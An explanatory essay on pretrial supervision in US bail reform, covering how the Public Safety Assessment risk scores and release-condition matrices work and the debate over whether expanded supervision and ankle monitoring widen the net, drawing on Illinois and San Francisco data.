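# Expanded pretrial supervision and unequal surveillance in risk-based bail policy

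## What is pretrial supervision, and how do risk scores decide who gets it?

Pretrial supervision is the monitoring or reporting duties that a court places on someone it has released to await trial. These duties can range from a monthly phone call to an ankle monitor and confinement at home. Release on these terms, called supervised release, is a middle option between letting a person go on a promise to return and holding the person in jail. Courts in the United States rely on it more as they move away from money bail. Many of those courts also consult a risk score, a number calculated from a person's age and record and used to rank how likely the person is to miss court or face a new arrest.

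The dispute over this arrangement is largely about who is supervised. A county can jail fewer people while supervising more. If risk scores and judges' decisions result in supervision mainly for groups that the police already watch closely, those groups gain some freedom from jail but come under more surveillance. How far that happens depends on the local points table, the grid that a committee filled in, and a judge who has a few minutes to decide.

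### From arrest to release

Suppose police arrest Dana, who is 22, for stealing a car. She has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, which brought no jail sentence, and she missed one court date last year. Another charge against her is still open. Within a day or so she appears before a judge, who has up to four options: release without conditions, release with conditions (such as supervision), money bail, or detention (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*).

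Under unconditional release, which many courts call release on recognizance, Dana must come to her hearings and usually must obey the law, but nobody checks on her between hearings. Under supervised release, someone does check on her. If the judge sets money bail, she stays in jail unless she or her family can pay it. If the judge orders detention, she stays in jail until trial regardless of what she can pay.

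Not every state offers all four. On September 18, 2023, Illinois became the first state to abolish money bail completely, under the Pretrial Fairness Act, which also narrowed the use of detention. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a report for the coalition that campaigned for the act, describes how it works. A prosecutor must first ask for detention, and can do so only for certain charges. The prosecutor must then show by clear and convincing evidence that the accused very probably committed the offense, that the accused poses a danger or is likely to flee on purpose, and that no release condition could deal with the risk. In Cook County, the judge records that last finding, based on the specific facts of the case, on the Clerk of the Circuit Court's *Order After Pretrial Detention Hearing* (2025). If the prosecutor does not ask for detention, the judge cannot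 order it and the hearing covers only release conditions.

All of this rests on the presumption of innocence. The court has not found Dana guilty of anything to do with the car, and it may never do so. Segal and colleagues report that in Cook County, which contains Chicago, only half of the detention-eligible cases that ended in 2024 or 2025 produced a conviction. A court therefore may not use bail to punish. In the Supreme Court's words, "liberty is the norm," and according to the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), restrictions before trial must serve a limited purpose. In practice, that means getting the person back to court and, where the facts support it, protecting the public.

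The least-restrictive rule follows from that principle. It says a judge should choose the mildest conditions that are sufficient. Illinois law applies the rule to every discretionary condition and sets a higher bar for electronic monitoring, which is supervision by a device that reports a person's location or presence at home. A judge there may order it only if nothing milder, alone or in combination, would prevent deliberate flight or protect an identifiable person from an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Federal pretrial officers have a similar rule. According to *Pretrial Supervision* (Bechtel, Connor and Lowenkamp, 2022), they must recommend the least restrictive conditions that will manage the risk, and the lowest of their five risk categories corresponds to release with no conditions. Even so, federal courts set conditions for 79 percent of the people they released between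 fiscal years 2011 and 2018. That figure doesn't show that judges broke the rule, since some of those people may have needed the conditions.

Under the rule, a judge has to decide whether something milder would work as well, which requires knowing what effect each condition has.

### Caseworkers and ankle monitors

What Dana would experience under supervision depends heavily on where the police arrested her.

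In New York City, nonprofit agencies supervise people awaiting trial. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Supervised Release Program* covers Brooklyn and Staten Island and assigns each participant a case manager, whereas most other jurisdictions use law enforcement officers. At check-ins, case managers remind participants of their next court date, ask what might keep them from attending, and offer referrals for services such as housing, work or drug treatment. Some of these services are voluntary, but a judge can require programming. Before each hearing, staff tell the judge, prosecutor and defense whether the participant has kept their appointments.

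The city's program began in 2016 with lower-level charges in some boroughs. According to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Supervised Release* page, it has accepted people facing any charge since the state's 2020 bail reform. Defendants could previously decline the program, but the same reform made it a form of non-monetary bail that a judge can order. The program was originally meant to replace money bail, and *Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* (Skemer, Redcross and Bloom, 2020) describes it as a way for judges to release some defendants under supervision "instead of setting bail." The Center for Justice Innovation now defines the group it serves a little more broadly, as people who might otherwise go to jail or who seem likely to miss court without the program. That second category can include people whom a judge would once have released without supervision,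 and part of the dispute over expansion is about how many of them there are.

Cook County's probation department runs its pretrial supervision. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Adult Probation Pretrial Services Division* supervises people charged with felonies, who report to an officer by phone and in person. Their risk scores determine how often they report. Officers also run regular criminal-history checks, verify jobs or schooling, and send reminders. Supervision lasts until the case ends unless the judge lifts it sooner.

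Some of these people also wear an ankle device, which can enforce either a nightly curfew or round-the-clock home detention. Radio-frequency devices communicate with a base station in the home and alert the department if the wearer is out of range during curfew hours. GPS devices track the wearer everywhere. In cases involving intimate partners, officers use GPS to set an exclusion zone around the protected person. They can also set an inclusion zone that the wearer must not leave. State law guarantees people on electronic monitoring two periods a week to go out for things like groceries and medical appointments.

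Pretrial supervision can mean talking to a social worker in New York or being allowed to leave home only twice a week in Chicago, so a count of people supervised combines very different restrictions. In the first six months after Illinois ended money bail, the Civic Federation (2024), a Chicago research group, found that the number of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County fell while ordinary supervision caseloads rose by 22 percent. Whether surveillance rose or fell overall in those months depends on how much weight a phone check-in is given relative to an ankle monitor.

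### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most prominent pretrial risk tool. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for its development, and an initiative called Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research helps courts use it. According to the initiative's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers used roughly 750,000 cases from about 300 jurisdictions to find which facts about a defendant best predicted trouble on release, then tested the tool on more than 500,000 further cases. The score is simple enough to calculate by hand, and the points for each factor are public.

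The PSA produces two scores and a flag. The failure-to-appear score measures the risk that a person will miss a court date, counting only absences that lead the court to issue a warrant or take a similar step. The new-criminal-arrest score (called "new criminal activity" in Cook County and older documents) measures the risk of any arrest while the person is out, including one by citation or summons. Both scores run from 1, the lowest risk, to 6. The violence flag is a yes-or-no indicator of the likelihood of an arrest for a violent offense.

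These outputs are based on nine factors, some of which appear in more than one form. The table applies the point values in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to Dana. A dash means the factor is not used in that column.

| Factor | Dana | Failure to appear | New criminal arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense violent | No | – | – | 0 |
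| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
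| Result | | Score 4 | Score 5 | No flag |

A conversion table turns the totals into the final scores. Three or four points on the first scale convert to a score of 4, and seven or eight on the second convert to a 5. Dana would need four points in the last column to trigger the flag.

The weights reflect the factors' statistical associations, not their seriousness. A pending charge, which is unproven, adds three points to the new-criminal-arrest total, while a prior felony conviction adds one (plus two more if any past conviction led to incarceration). Being 22 or younger adds two. If Dana had no open case, her new-criminal-arrest score would drop from 5 to 3, while her failure-to-appear score would stay at 4. If she had instead been 23 at arrest, with everything else unchanged, her new-criminal-arrest score would be 4.

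The PSA does not use race, employment, housing, family ties, mental health or drug use. It also excludes juvenile records, as the Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) states explicitly. The current charge affects only the violence flag, not the two numbered scores, so someone with no record who faces a murder charge can score 1 and 1, or 1 and 2 if young.

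The outcomes that the scores predict are also imprecise. The failure-to-appear score doesn't distinguish between a person who flees the state and one who mixes up a date, although under Illinois law an isolated missed hearing is not evidence of willful flight. Arrests depend on police decisions as well as on what people do, so the score that predicts arrest partly predicts where officers will be looking.

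The scores also aren't percentages. Where researchers developed and validated the PSA, people who scored 1 on either scale had roughly a 90 percent chance of success. A county that adopts the tool has to collect its own data to learn its local rates.

### From a pair of scores to a recommendation

The PSA does not itself recommend anything. Someone has to decide that a 4 and a 5 mean weekly check-ins, and a decision matrix records that choice. The makers of the PSA call it a Release Conditions Matrix. Cook County called its version the Decision-Making Framework, and *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) uses the same name for that city's matrix.

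Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells each jurisdiction to create its own matrix. A committee of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, pretrial staff and others assigns a release level to every box in a grid with one score along each side, then lists the conditions for each level. Here is an invented grid, coarser than a real one, that follows the guide's advice to leave low scorers mostly alone. Everyone on this grid gets court reminders.

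| | New-criminal-arrest score 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure-to-appear score 1–2** | No supervision | No supervision | Monthly check-in |
| **3–4** | No supervision | Monthly check-in | Weekly check-in |
| **5–6** | Monthly check-in | Weekly check-in | Weekly check-in and case-specific conditions |

Dana's scores of 4 and 5 put her in the right-hand box of the middle row, where the recommendation is weekly check-ins. If she were 23, she would be one box to the left, with monthly check-ins.

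The lines between boxes are policy choices. If the committee changed the center box to "no supervision," everybody with middling scores would leave the supervised population, even though their scores had not changed. Two counties with identical defendants and the same PSA can therefore supervise very different shares of them. The guide also tells committees to consider local staff and services, so the budget has some influence on where the lines go. A committee drawing its first grid has no local success rates to use.

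The matrix does not include jail as an option. Under the guide, state and federal law determine who is eligible for detention, and the matrix applies only after a judge has decided to release someone.

Many places add the charge back in. In the guide's example, a person with no record faces a first-degree violent charge, and the grid alone would suggest few conditions or none. Committees therefore often tell judges to consider a higher level for certain offenses, whatever the scores. Cook County's framework counts the severity of the charge along with the two scores and the flag. Its recommendations range from release without conditions, through reminders and record checks, to pretrial supervision, electronic monitoring and "maximum conditions if released." Every such override weakens the link between score and outcome. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* cautions that giving the charge more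 weight than the risk score in a matrix may limit what the tool can do to manage risk.

### Where the judge comes in

The judge can ignore all of it. Dana's lawyer might explain that she missed last year's court date because she was in the hospital, and that she now has a steady job and lives with her parents. A judge who believes this could release her with only reminders. Another judge might hear the prosecutor describe the open case and order a curfew with an ankle monitor. Both decisions would be consistent with the PSA, whose makers state that the judge always makes the final decision.

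It is less clear how often judges depart from the matrix. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* cites one study in which they usually followed it, but courtroom observers in Chicago saw something quite different. In May and June 2025, volunteers working with Segal and colleagues recorded 167 detention hearings. About three in ten defendants scored 1 for missing court and no more than 2 for new arrests, at or near the bottom of both scales. According to the points table, a person with these scores has no pending charge, adult conviction or missed court date, and could get a 2 for new arrests only by being 22 or younger. Judges jailed 58.7 percent of these low scorers and put another 21.7 percent on electronic monitoring, which was about half of those they released.

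The observers attended only hearings where a prosecutor had already asked for detention, which most people arrested in the county never have. Two thirds of these hearings involved gun possession, and about fifty defendants had low scores. Some of the outcomes may not have departed from the matrix, since detention is a separate legal question and Cook County's framework takes the charge into account. Still, the observations show that a very low score gave these defendants little protection once a prosecutor had asked for detention.

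### How common the tools are in 2026

Use of the PSA is still spreading. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 individual counties and cities, three of which started in 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the list relies on places to report their own use. For example, it includes only four Illinois counties, but Segal and colleagues say the tool is used across most of the state.

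Some places use other tools instead of the PSA, including ones from Ohio and Virginia that other states have borrowed. The last broad national count dates from 2019 and 2020, when the Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools* survey estimated that over 60 percent of Americans lived somewhere that used a pretrial risk tool. It found the PSA in five states and 59 other counties. The two tallies aren't exactly comparable, but the growth in counties is too large to be explained by differences in counting. *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment* (Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues, 2025) also describes adoption as increasing.

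Cook County adopted the PSA in 2015 and still uses it, since the observers in 2025 were recording the scores. It very likely still uses its matrix too, because the court's website says staff give the judge the two scores, the flag and a recommendation from "a decision-making framework." That description may be out of date, though, as it is undated and still names the Sheriff's electronic monitoring program, which the county has been merging into the Chief Judge's.

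### What the score leaves unanswered

Dana's 4 and 5 roughly indicate her risk if the court released her without supervision. They are only a rough guide because the scores are based on how people with similar records behaved on pretrial release, under whatever conditions their courts had set, and some of those people were probably supervised.

The larger problem is that a risk score doesn't measure how much supervision would change a defendant's risk. Suppose that Dana and another defendant, Luis, would each have a 30 percent chance of missing court without supervision. Dana loses track of dates, and a weekly call would cut her risk to 15 percent. Luis can't get time off work, and a weekly appointment would only make him miss another shift, so his risk would stay at 30 percent or rise. The treatment effect of supervision, meaning the change it causes, is a drop of 15 percentage points for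 Dana and no change or an increase for Luis. The PSA could still give them the same scores, and the matrix would then assign both to weekly check-ins.

Liu and colleagues see this as a general weakness of prediction tools in public services, where an agency forecasts an outcome accurately and then assumes that its intervention will improve it. In bail, that assumption rests on what practitioners call the risk principle, the idea that supervision does the most good for people at moderate or high risk and little or none for the rest. The matrix guide explicitly adopts this principle. It may well be true, but accurate scores can't confirm it because it is a claim about the effect of supervision. Program statistics alone don't establish that effect either. The Center for Justice Innovation reports that its participants make 87 percent of their court appearances, but judging the program's effect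 requires knowing how many they would have made without it.

To apply the least-restrictive rule, Dana's judge needs to know what weekly check-ins would achieve that a text message would not. Dana's risk scores don't provide that information.

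## Why do advocates object to expanding supervision, and what do its defenders answer?

A judge who doesn't know whether weekly check-ins would help a defendant may order them anyway as an easy precaution. Many advocates of bail reform fear that, across thousands of cases, such precautions will replace crowded jails with a large supervised population from the same neighborhoods. They want courts to release more people with no conditions. Other reformers defend supervision because they think judges will stop jailing defendants only if they have an alternative.

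### The argument against expansion

The advocates' case has four premises, three of which are mainly about facts.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion reaches people who would have gone free | Empirical | Nearly everyone newly supervised would have been in jail |
| It falls mostly on groups that police already watch closely | Empirical | Courts supervise all groups at similar rates |
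| Monitoring harms people and exposes them to further enforcement | Mostly empirical | Duties are light, and few people go to jail for breaking them |
| Concentrating that harm on those groups is unfair, even if fewer people are in jail | Moral | Only the total loss of liberty matters, not who bears it |

If all four hold, expanding supervision has a cost in fairness even where the jail population falls.

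Net-widening usually means supervising people whom a court would otherwise have released without supervision. In interviews for its website Mapping Pretrial Injustice, the Media Mobilizing Project heard that courts in some counties were putting GPS monitors on people who would once have gone home on a promise to return or after paying a bond. Several places, including Lee County in Florida and Santa Clara County in California, also reported more monitoring after they adopted a risk tool. But the project adds that these places were releasing more people, only under surveillance, so some of the people on monitors had probably come out of jail. Monitoring people instead of jailing them isn't net-widening, but a simple count of monitors includes both groups.

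*Mass Surveillance as Racialized Control* (Balakrishnan, 2024) has more direct evidence from San Francisco. Analysts for the city found that 9 to 12 percent of people on monitors had been recommended for release without active supervision. Without monitoring, some of them might still have faced money bail or jail, since judges can ignore recommendations. Balakrishnan also notes that the jail population did not fall as monitoring grew, which suggests that many of the newly monitored would otherwise have been free. She cautions that poor data make it hard to prove that bail reform caused the growth in monitoring.

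This worry has a precedent. *From Decarceration to E-carceration* (Arnett, 2019) reviews earlier programs meant to replace prison, such as house arrest, boot camps and intensive supervision. Critics found that these programs tended to take people who were already heading for probation, and especially Black and Latino people whom courts would probably have released if the programs hadn't existed.

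Counts from several large counties support the claim that monitoring falls most heavily on Black defendants, but they do little on their own to resolve the dispute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, observes that the racial disparity among people on monitors in Cook County mirrors the disparity among people who are incarcerated. A program that only moved people from jail to monitors would produce the same pattern.

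Advocates argue that both the restrictions and the consequences of breaking them harm people. A monitor's dead battery can lead to an arrest, according to The Bail Project's *Policy Position Brief*, so a person can end up back in jail without committing a new offense. The monitoring, the restrictions, the costs and this risk of punishment together make up the surveillance burden. Arnett describes the effect of ankle monitors as "sever and tether" because they cut people off from work and family while tying them to the authorities. He also cites research suggesting that people under surveillance avoid institutions that could help them. Much of that research concerns people released after a conviction, so it may not fully apply to people awaiting trial.

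Critics give several moral reasons for objecting to expanded supervision. Arnett thinks the deeper harm of mass incarceration is that it keeps poor people and racial minorities at the bottom of society. Moving the same people from jail or prison to electronic monitoring would leave that harm largely in place. Balakrishnan objects that courts impose "racialized control" on people whom the law presumes innocent, with few procedural protections. Some advocacy groups say more simply that monitoring should not fall disproportionately on people of color or the poor.

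Taken alone, the simpler rule would let a county comply by putting more white defendants on monitors. Hardly any advocates who make this argument would want that. They object to the gap because they think surveillance is harmful in itself.

Showing that a risk tool passes a statistical fairness test doesn't resolve the moral objection either. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, argues that a tool can predict equally well for Black and white defendants while the court process around it is still unfair to them. He would judge the process by how courts reach decisions and what happens to people. However, he lists only unconditional release, money bail and detention as possible decisions, leaving out supervised release, which these advocates most want people to count.

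### Limits or an end

The best-known version of the argument comes from James Kilgore, an activist and researcher who spent a year on an ankle monitor after six and a half years in prison. In Open Society Foundations' *Monitoring the Use of Electronic Monitoring*, he recalls that his 95-year-old mother phoned one night with chest pains and he could not go to her without his parole agent's permission. In March 2018, he and the Center for Media Justice, now called MediaJustice, published ten guidelines for using monitors. More than fifty organizations endorsed them, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the NAACP.

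One guideline, headed "No net widening," is broader than the usual meaning of the term. It rules out monitoring more people from groups already on monitors, monitoring new groups, and adding monitors to milder forms of supervision. Read literally, it would stop a county from releasing 500 people from jail onto monitors, even if all 500 would otherwise have stayed in jail.

Kilgore's position seems to have hardened. In 2015 he wrote that monitoring was "not going to go away" and proposed 14 principles for governing it (Kajstura, 2015, *Alternative to incarceration?*). Four years later his project, Challenging E-Carceration (2019), asked an Illinois Supreme Court commission to encourage a ban on pretrial monitoring and offered the guidelines as a fallback.

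Several other groups also want to end monitoring but propose limits on it in the meantime. The ACLU calls monitoring "a failed reform" and wants to reduce its harms until courts abandon it, according to the National Criminal Justice Association. The ACLU of Florida lists the interim demands, which include access to a lawyer, standard procedures for appeals, and credit for time spent on a monitor. The Bail Project also opposes pretrial monitoring. If courts insist on it, the group would accept it only as a last resort before detention, to prevent deliberate flight or imminent harm to identifiable people.

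In Chicago, the Coalition to End Money Bond's *Principles for Respecting the Rights of People on Pretrial Electronic Monitoring* calls for Cook County to limit monitoring, "if used at all," and to work toward ending it. Days before Illinois abolished money bail, a church representative told judges that monitoring was "not a substitute for money bond," WBEZ (2023) reported.

Other advocates focus on limiting monitoring. EFF wants the police to get a warrant or other court order before using monitors to track someone's location. Balakrishnan wants courts to treat monitoring as a serious loss of liberty and give defendants the corresponding due-process protections. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which endorsed Kilgore's guidelines and is quoted in The Progressive, holds that judges must choose the least restrictive conditions and may not settle for "it's better than being in jail."

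If researchers showed that every monitor in a county had replaced a jail cell, people who want only to limit monitoring could accept the program, but those who want to end monitoring altogether probably could not. They object to monitoring as "e-carceration," a term that the activist Malkia Devich-Cyril coined in 2015 and that Kilgore defines as using technology to deprive people of their liberty. On this view, a county that replaces cells with monitors is still incarcerating people, only in a different place.

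Nearly all of these groups criticize ankle monitors and house arrest rather than supervision in general. The Bail Project suggests phone or in-person reporting as a milder way to manage risk, and Challenging E-Carceration would rather spend the money on housing, treatment, rides to court and reminders. Their argument is therefore much weaker against a monthly phone call than against home confinement.

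### Supervision as the way out of jail

Reformers who defend supervision often start from what judges and prosecutors will accept. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that some people behind bars pose little danger but won't be released unless another measure can serve the same purpose as confinement. It sees location monitoring as an option between ordinary supervision and incarceration. It wants far fewer people in jail or prison and fewer under supervision, but with a larger share of those still supervised wearing monitors.

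The center admits that current programs work badly. It would cut or abolish the fees that many agencies charge people who wear monitors. It describes an Indiana program in which monitors on 325 people set off 1,100 alerts in a month, only 10 of which led to enforced violations.

Its case is mainly about people who have been convicted, and only part of it carries over to bail. It wants monitoring to serve partly as retribution, which a court may not pursue before trial. The political point carries over better. Balakrishnan reports that Robin Steinberg, who heads the Bail Project and opposes monitoring, has said you would be "hard-pressed" to find a state bail-reform law that doesn't allow for it. If monitoring is that common, legislators may well see it as a concession needed to pass reform. New York City's criminal justice director made a practical argument for monitoring in 2020, when courts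 there began using ankle monitors before trial. She said they were helping to limit the number of people in custody during the pandemic.

Advocates cite New Jersey as a counterexample, since it almost eliminated money bail and cut pretrial jailing. According to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *60+ Organizations Call to Reduce Electronic Monitoring in Cook County* (2023), missed court dates and rearrests there did not rise. A county-commissioned review found nearly nine times as many people on pretrial monitors in Cook County as in all of New Jersey. This suggests that a state can cut pretrial jailing without relying heavily on ankle monitors, but not necessarily without supervision, because New Jersey also expanded its pretrial services to give judges more supervision options.

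The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Stop the Expansion of Electronic Monitoring in Cook County* makes a less persuasive argument. It notes that most people on monitors attend all their court dates and that under 1 percent are rearrested for alleged violence, and concludes that they could safely go without the restrictions. But a defender of monitoring could cite the same figures as proof that it works.

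Supporters of service-based programs instead reply that supervision need not resemble jail. The reminders and referrals from New York City's case managers are close to what Challenging E-Carceration says it would fund instead of monitors. Kilgore is still wary of mixing help with control. In Truthout's *Let’s Fight for Freedom From Electronic Monitors and E-Carceration*, he criticizes phone apps that combine court reminders and service referrals with location tracking, because officials can use them to reward or punish behavior.

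New York's program doesn't depend on location tracking, and a caseworker is less intrusive than an ankle monitor. But it isn't purely voluntary, and it can still bring people under supervision who would otherwise have been released without it.

### Wiseman's right to be monitored

The most developed defense of replacing jail with monitoring is legal. In *Pretrial Detention and the Right to Be Monitored*, Wiseman (2014) starts with people whom courts jail because they can't pay bail, not because they are dangerous. He notes that about 30 percent of state defendants with bonds under $5,000 stayed in jail.

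The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive bail." Wiseman proposes that bail is excessive when it is substantially more burdensome than the government's purpose requires. If the purpose is to get defendants to court, and a monitor can do that as well as money bail, at no greater cost and without jail, then jailing them because they can't pay is excessive. Wiseman therefore argues that these defendants should have a right to choose monitoring once the technology is proven. The right would not extend to people whom a court detains as dangerous.

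On privacy, Wiseman replies that a person in jail has almost none, since guards and other inmates watch them nearly all the time. On equality, he says monitoring would narrow the gap between defendants who can buy their freedom and those who can't.

He doubts that cheap monitoring would widen the net by leading the state to prosecute many more people, because policing and charging decisions determine that number. But he accepts that judges would probably put monitors on some defendants whom they would previously have released with less supervision. He thinks the gains for people leaving jail would usually outweigh the harm to those defendants, and he calls monitoring "an evil, but a lesser one." He adds that the balance gets worse as monitoring becomes more invasive, because people leaving jail gain less and people who would have been free lose more.

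This argument is stronger than a general claim that monitors are humane, because it applies to people who would clearly be in jail otherwise. But it doesn't apply in Illinois, where courts can no longer jail anyone for failing to post bail. And if bail is excessive whenever a milder measure would work as well, the same reasoning counts against using an ankle monitor when a text message would work as well.

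### Is a monitor better than jail?

The law professor Kate Weisburd (2022), in *Punitive Surveillance*, criticizes presenting invasive monitoring as a humane substitute for incarceration. She cites Wiseman among the scholars who consider the loss of rights acceptable if it keeps people out of a cell. Weisburd develops the objection in *Carceral Surveillance and the Dangers of “Better-than-Incarceration” Reasoning*, written with Kilgore and Sanders, who have both worn monitors. The three accept that a day on a monitor may be better than a day in jail, and that the comparison is sometimes appropriate. They object that people apply it to everyone on a monitor, without evidence that all of them would otherwise be locked up.

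Advocates also point out that comparing monitoring with jail leaves out a third option, release without a monitor. A defense lawyer whose client is in jail may have to ask for a monitor, but a judge can release the client without one. In their view, the client's consent isn't enough to justify monitoring if the only alternative offered is jail. Kilgore similarly writes in his Truthout essay that he would never tell someone in jail to turn down a monitor, but he won't campaign for monitors as a policy.

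The objection is sound as far as it goes. A monitor gives Dana back part of her freedom if the judge would otherwise have jailed her, but takes freedom away if the judge would have sent her home with reminders. But the uncertainty also affects the advocates' own case. Kilgore and colleagues say it is impossible to know with any confidence who would be incarcerated without monitors. If so, it is equally impossible to know who would have gone free, and net-widening is just as hard to prove. Jail totals give only a rough indication, because a rise in arrests could keep a jail full even if some people were being monitored instead of jailed.

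Expanded monitoring can reduce total harm if enough of the newly monitored people would otherwise be in jail. Let *s* be the share who would be, and count the harm of a day in jail as 1 and the harm of a day on a monitor as *m*, a number between 0 and 1. Each person who would otherwise be in jail gains 1 − *m* per day, and each of the others loses *m*. The average gain is *s*(1 − *m*) − (1 − *s*)*m* = *s* − *m*, so monitoring reduces total harm only if *s* is larger than *m*.

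If a day on a monitor is a third as bad as a day in jail, a monitoring program does more good than harm only when more than a third of the people on monitors would otherwise spend the same time in jail. Below that threshold, it does more harm than good, even though the jail population falls. The threshold doubles to two thirds if people spend twice as long on monitors as they would have spent in jail. Some people stay on monitors for years, including a San Francisco man Balakrishnan interviewed, who spent 1,277 days on one before prosecutors dropped his case.

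The value of *m* also varies from person to person. Arnett describes a survey of more than 1,000 Kentucky prisoners who were within a year of release or parole. Researchers asked how many months of monitoring they would accept to avoid 12 months in prison, and counted anyone who would accept 13 or more as preferring monitoring. Black prisoners were significantly less likely than white prisoners to prefer it. These prisoners weren't awaiting trial, but if the same is true of defendants, monitoring has to replace more jail time to benefit Black defendants than to benefit white defendants.

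The same racial gap in monitoring can therefore reflect either a benefit or a harm to Black defendants. They may have gained more from the program than any other group if most of those on monitors would otherwise have been in jail, but they have probably lost the most if most would have gone free.

Wiseman describes a rule from a small Scottish trial that makes it easier to tell which case applies. Judges could consider a monitor only after they had refused bail, and only if the defendant applied for one. He reports that this seems to have kept monitors from being imposed on people who would otherwise have been released without one. The rule isn't foolproof, since a judge who knows that a monitor is available might refuse bail more readily.

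## Has supervision grown, and which groups carry most of it?

Courts rarely record what a judge would have done without the option of supervision, so nobody can directly count how many newly supervised people would otherwise be in jail. But counties count the people they jail, supervise and release, and changes in those totals allow a rough estimate.

### Counting who would have gone free

Suppose a county arrests 1,000 people a year, both before and after it expands supervision.

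| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| Supervised release | 100 | 350 | +250 |
| Unconditional release | 500 | 350 | −150 |

The county now jails 100 fewer people, a drop of a quarter, but supervises 250 more. The total in jail or under supervision has risen from 500 to 650, and on net the additional 150 are people who would otherwise have gone free.

In this county, 40 percent of the added supervision replaces jail. By the harm calculation in the previous section, the change does more good than harm only if a day under supervision is less than 40 percent as bad as a day in jail, assuming both last equally long.

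Net-widening could be higher than 150. Suppose the county also started to unconditionally release 50 people it would previously have jailed. The totals in the table would be the same if 200 people were supervised instead of released unconditionally and only 50 were supervised instead of jailed.

The method also assumes that the county's police arrest similar people on similar charges in both years. If police make more arrests on serious charges, supervision can grow even though judges make decisions the same way as before. And many agencies publish only the number of people under supervision on a given day, which also goes up when cases take longer.

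### Illinois

In *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025) at Loyola University Chicago compare Illinois in July 2023, two months before the state ended money bail, with July 2025. Fewer people were in jail awaiting trial in 2025, but supervision had grown by more than jail had shrunk, so the total number of people in jail or under supervision rose by 17 percent. In rural counties, the number under supervision rose by 138 percent.

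Griffin (2025), in *Front & Center Newsletter #11*, puts the statewide increase at about 6,500 people. This is the rise in the number supervised minus the fall in the number jailed, so it corresponds to the 150 in the invented county. More arrests or slower cases could explain some of the increase, but net-widening probably explains a good part of it.

Olson and colleagues attribute much of the growth in supervision to the Office of Statewide Pretrial Services, so the end of money bail may not be the main cause. Illinois launched the agency in 2021, and it began offering state-funded supervision in 2023. Before then, most counties had no pretrial services, so judges there could release a defendant or require a bond but usually couldn't order supervision. Griffin reports that the agency now works in 82 of the state's 102 counties.

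This explanation partly supports the advocates' fear, since judges who gained the option of supervision used it heavily. But some of the people they supervised would otherwise have had to pay a bond to be released, and others would have stayed in jail because they couldn't afford one.

The fall in jail numbers has also been fragile. Olson, Griffin and Stemen report in *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population?* that Cook County's jail population dropped 14 percent, or nearly 800 people, in the first three and a half months after the law took effect. By July 2025, Cook, Lake and Kane counties were all holding more people before trial than they had under money bail. Practitioners told the Loyola researchers that courts were jailing more people for breaking release conditions. If so, some supervision may be adding to the jail population.

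Griffin thinks two other factors probably contributed to the rise in Cook County's jail population. New leadership in the State's Attorney's Office changed its policy on seeking detention, and the sheriff was phasing out his electronic monitoring program. The Circuit Court of Cook County took over all new participants in April 2025. If phasing out the sheriff's program did increase the jail population, the program had been keeping some people out of jail, as defenders of monitoring claim.

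Trends in ankle monitoring differ from those in supervision as a whole. The number of people on monitors in Cook County peaked at 5,000 in 2021, according to Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*. In 2026 the chief judge's office counted 3,048 people on monitors while facing charges, according to CBS News' *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL*. Statewide, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) put the number of monitored pretrial defendants at over 5,500 in June and set up a task force to address what it called a growing number. Monitor use may therefore have fallen in Cook County since its peak while rising statewide.

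### San Francisco after the *Humphrey* ruling

San Francisco has clearer evidence of net-widening, because researchers there tracked what happened to cases as well as the number of people under supervision. In January 2018, a California appeals court ruled in *In re Humphrey* that judges must consider what a defendant can afford before setting bail and must choose the least restrictive non-financial conditions. The court mentioned electronic monitoring as one such condition.

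Judges took up the suggestion, and San Francisco's releases onto electronic monitors rose from 89 in 2017 to 566 in 2018 and 1,659 in 2021 (Skog and Lacoe, 2022, *Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in San Francisco*). The pandemic contributed to the later growth because the county was trying to empty its jail.

By the time the state's supreme court upheld the ruling in March 2021, outcomes of filed cases had shifted as follows. The first three rows come from Inquest's *Jail by Another Name*, and the last row covers the remaining cases.

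| Outcome per 100 filed cases | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | 25 | 22 | −3 |
| Release on cash bail | 22 | 14 | −8 |
| Release to intensive case management or electronic monitoring | 14 | 28 | +14 |
| Everything else | 39 | 36 | −3 |

Only 3 of the 14 added supervision cases match a fall in detention. The other 11, nearly 80 percent, match falls in cash bail and other kinds of release. On these figures, most of the growth was net-widening, as Inquest also concludes.

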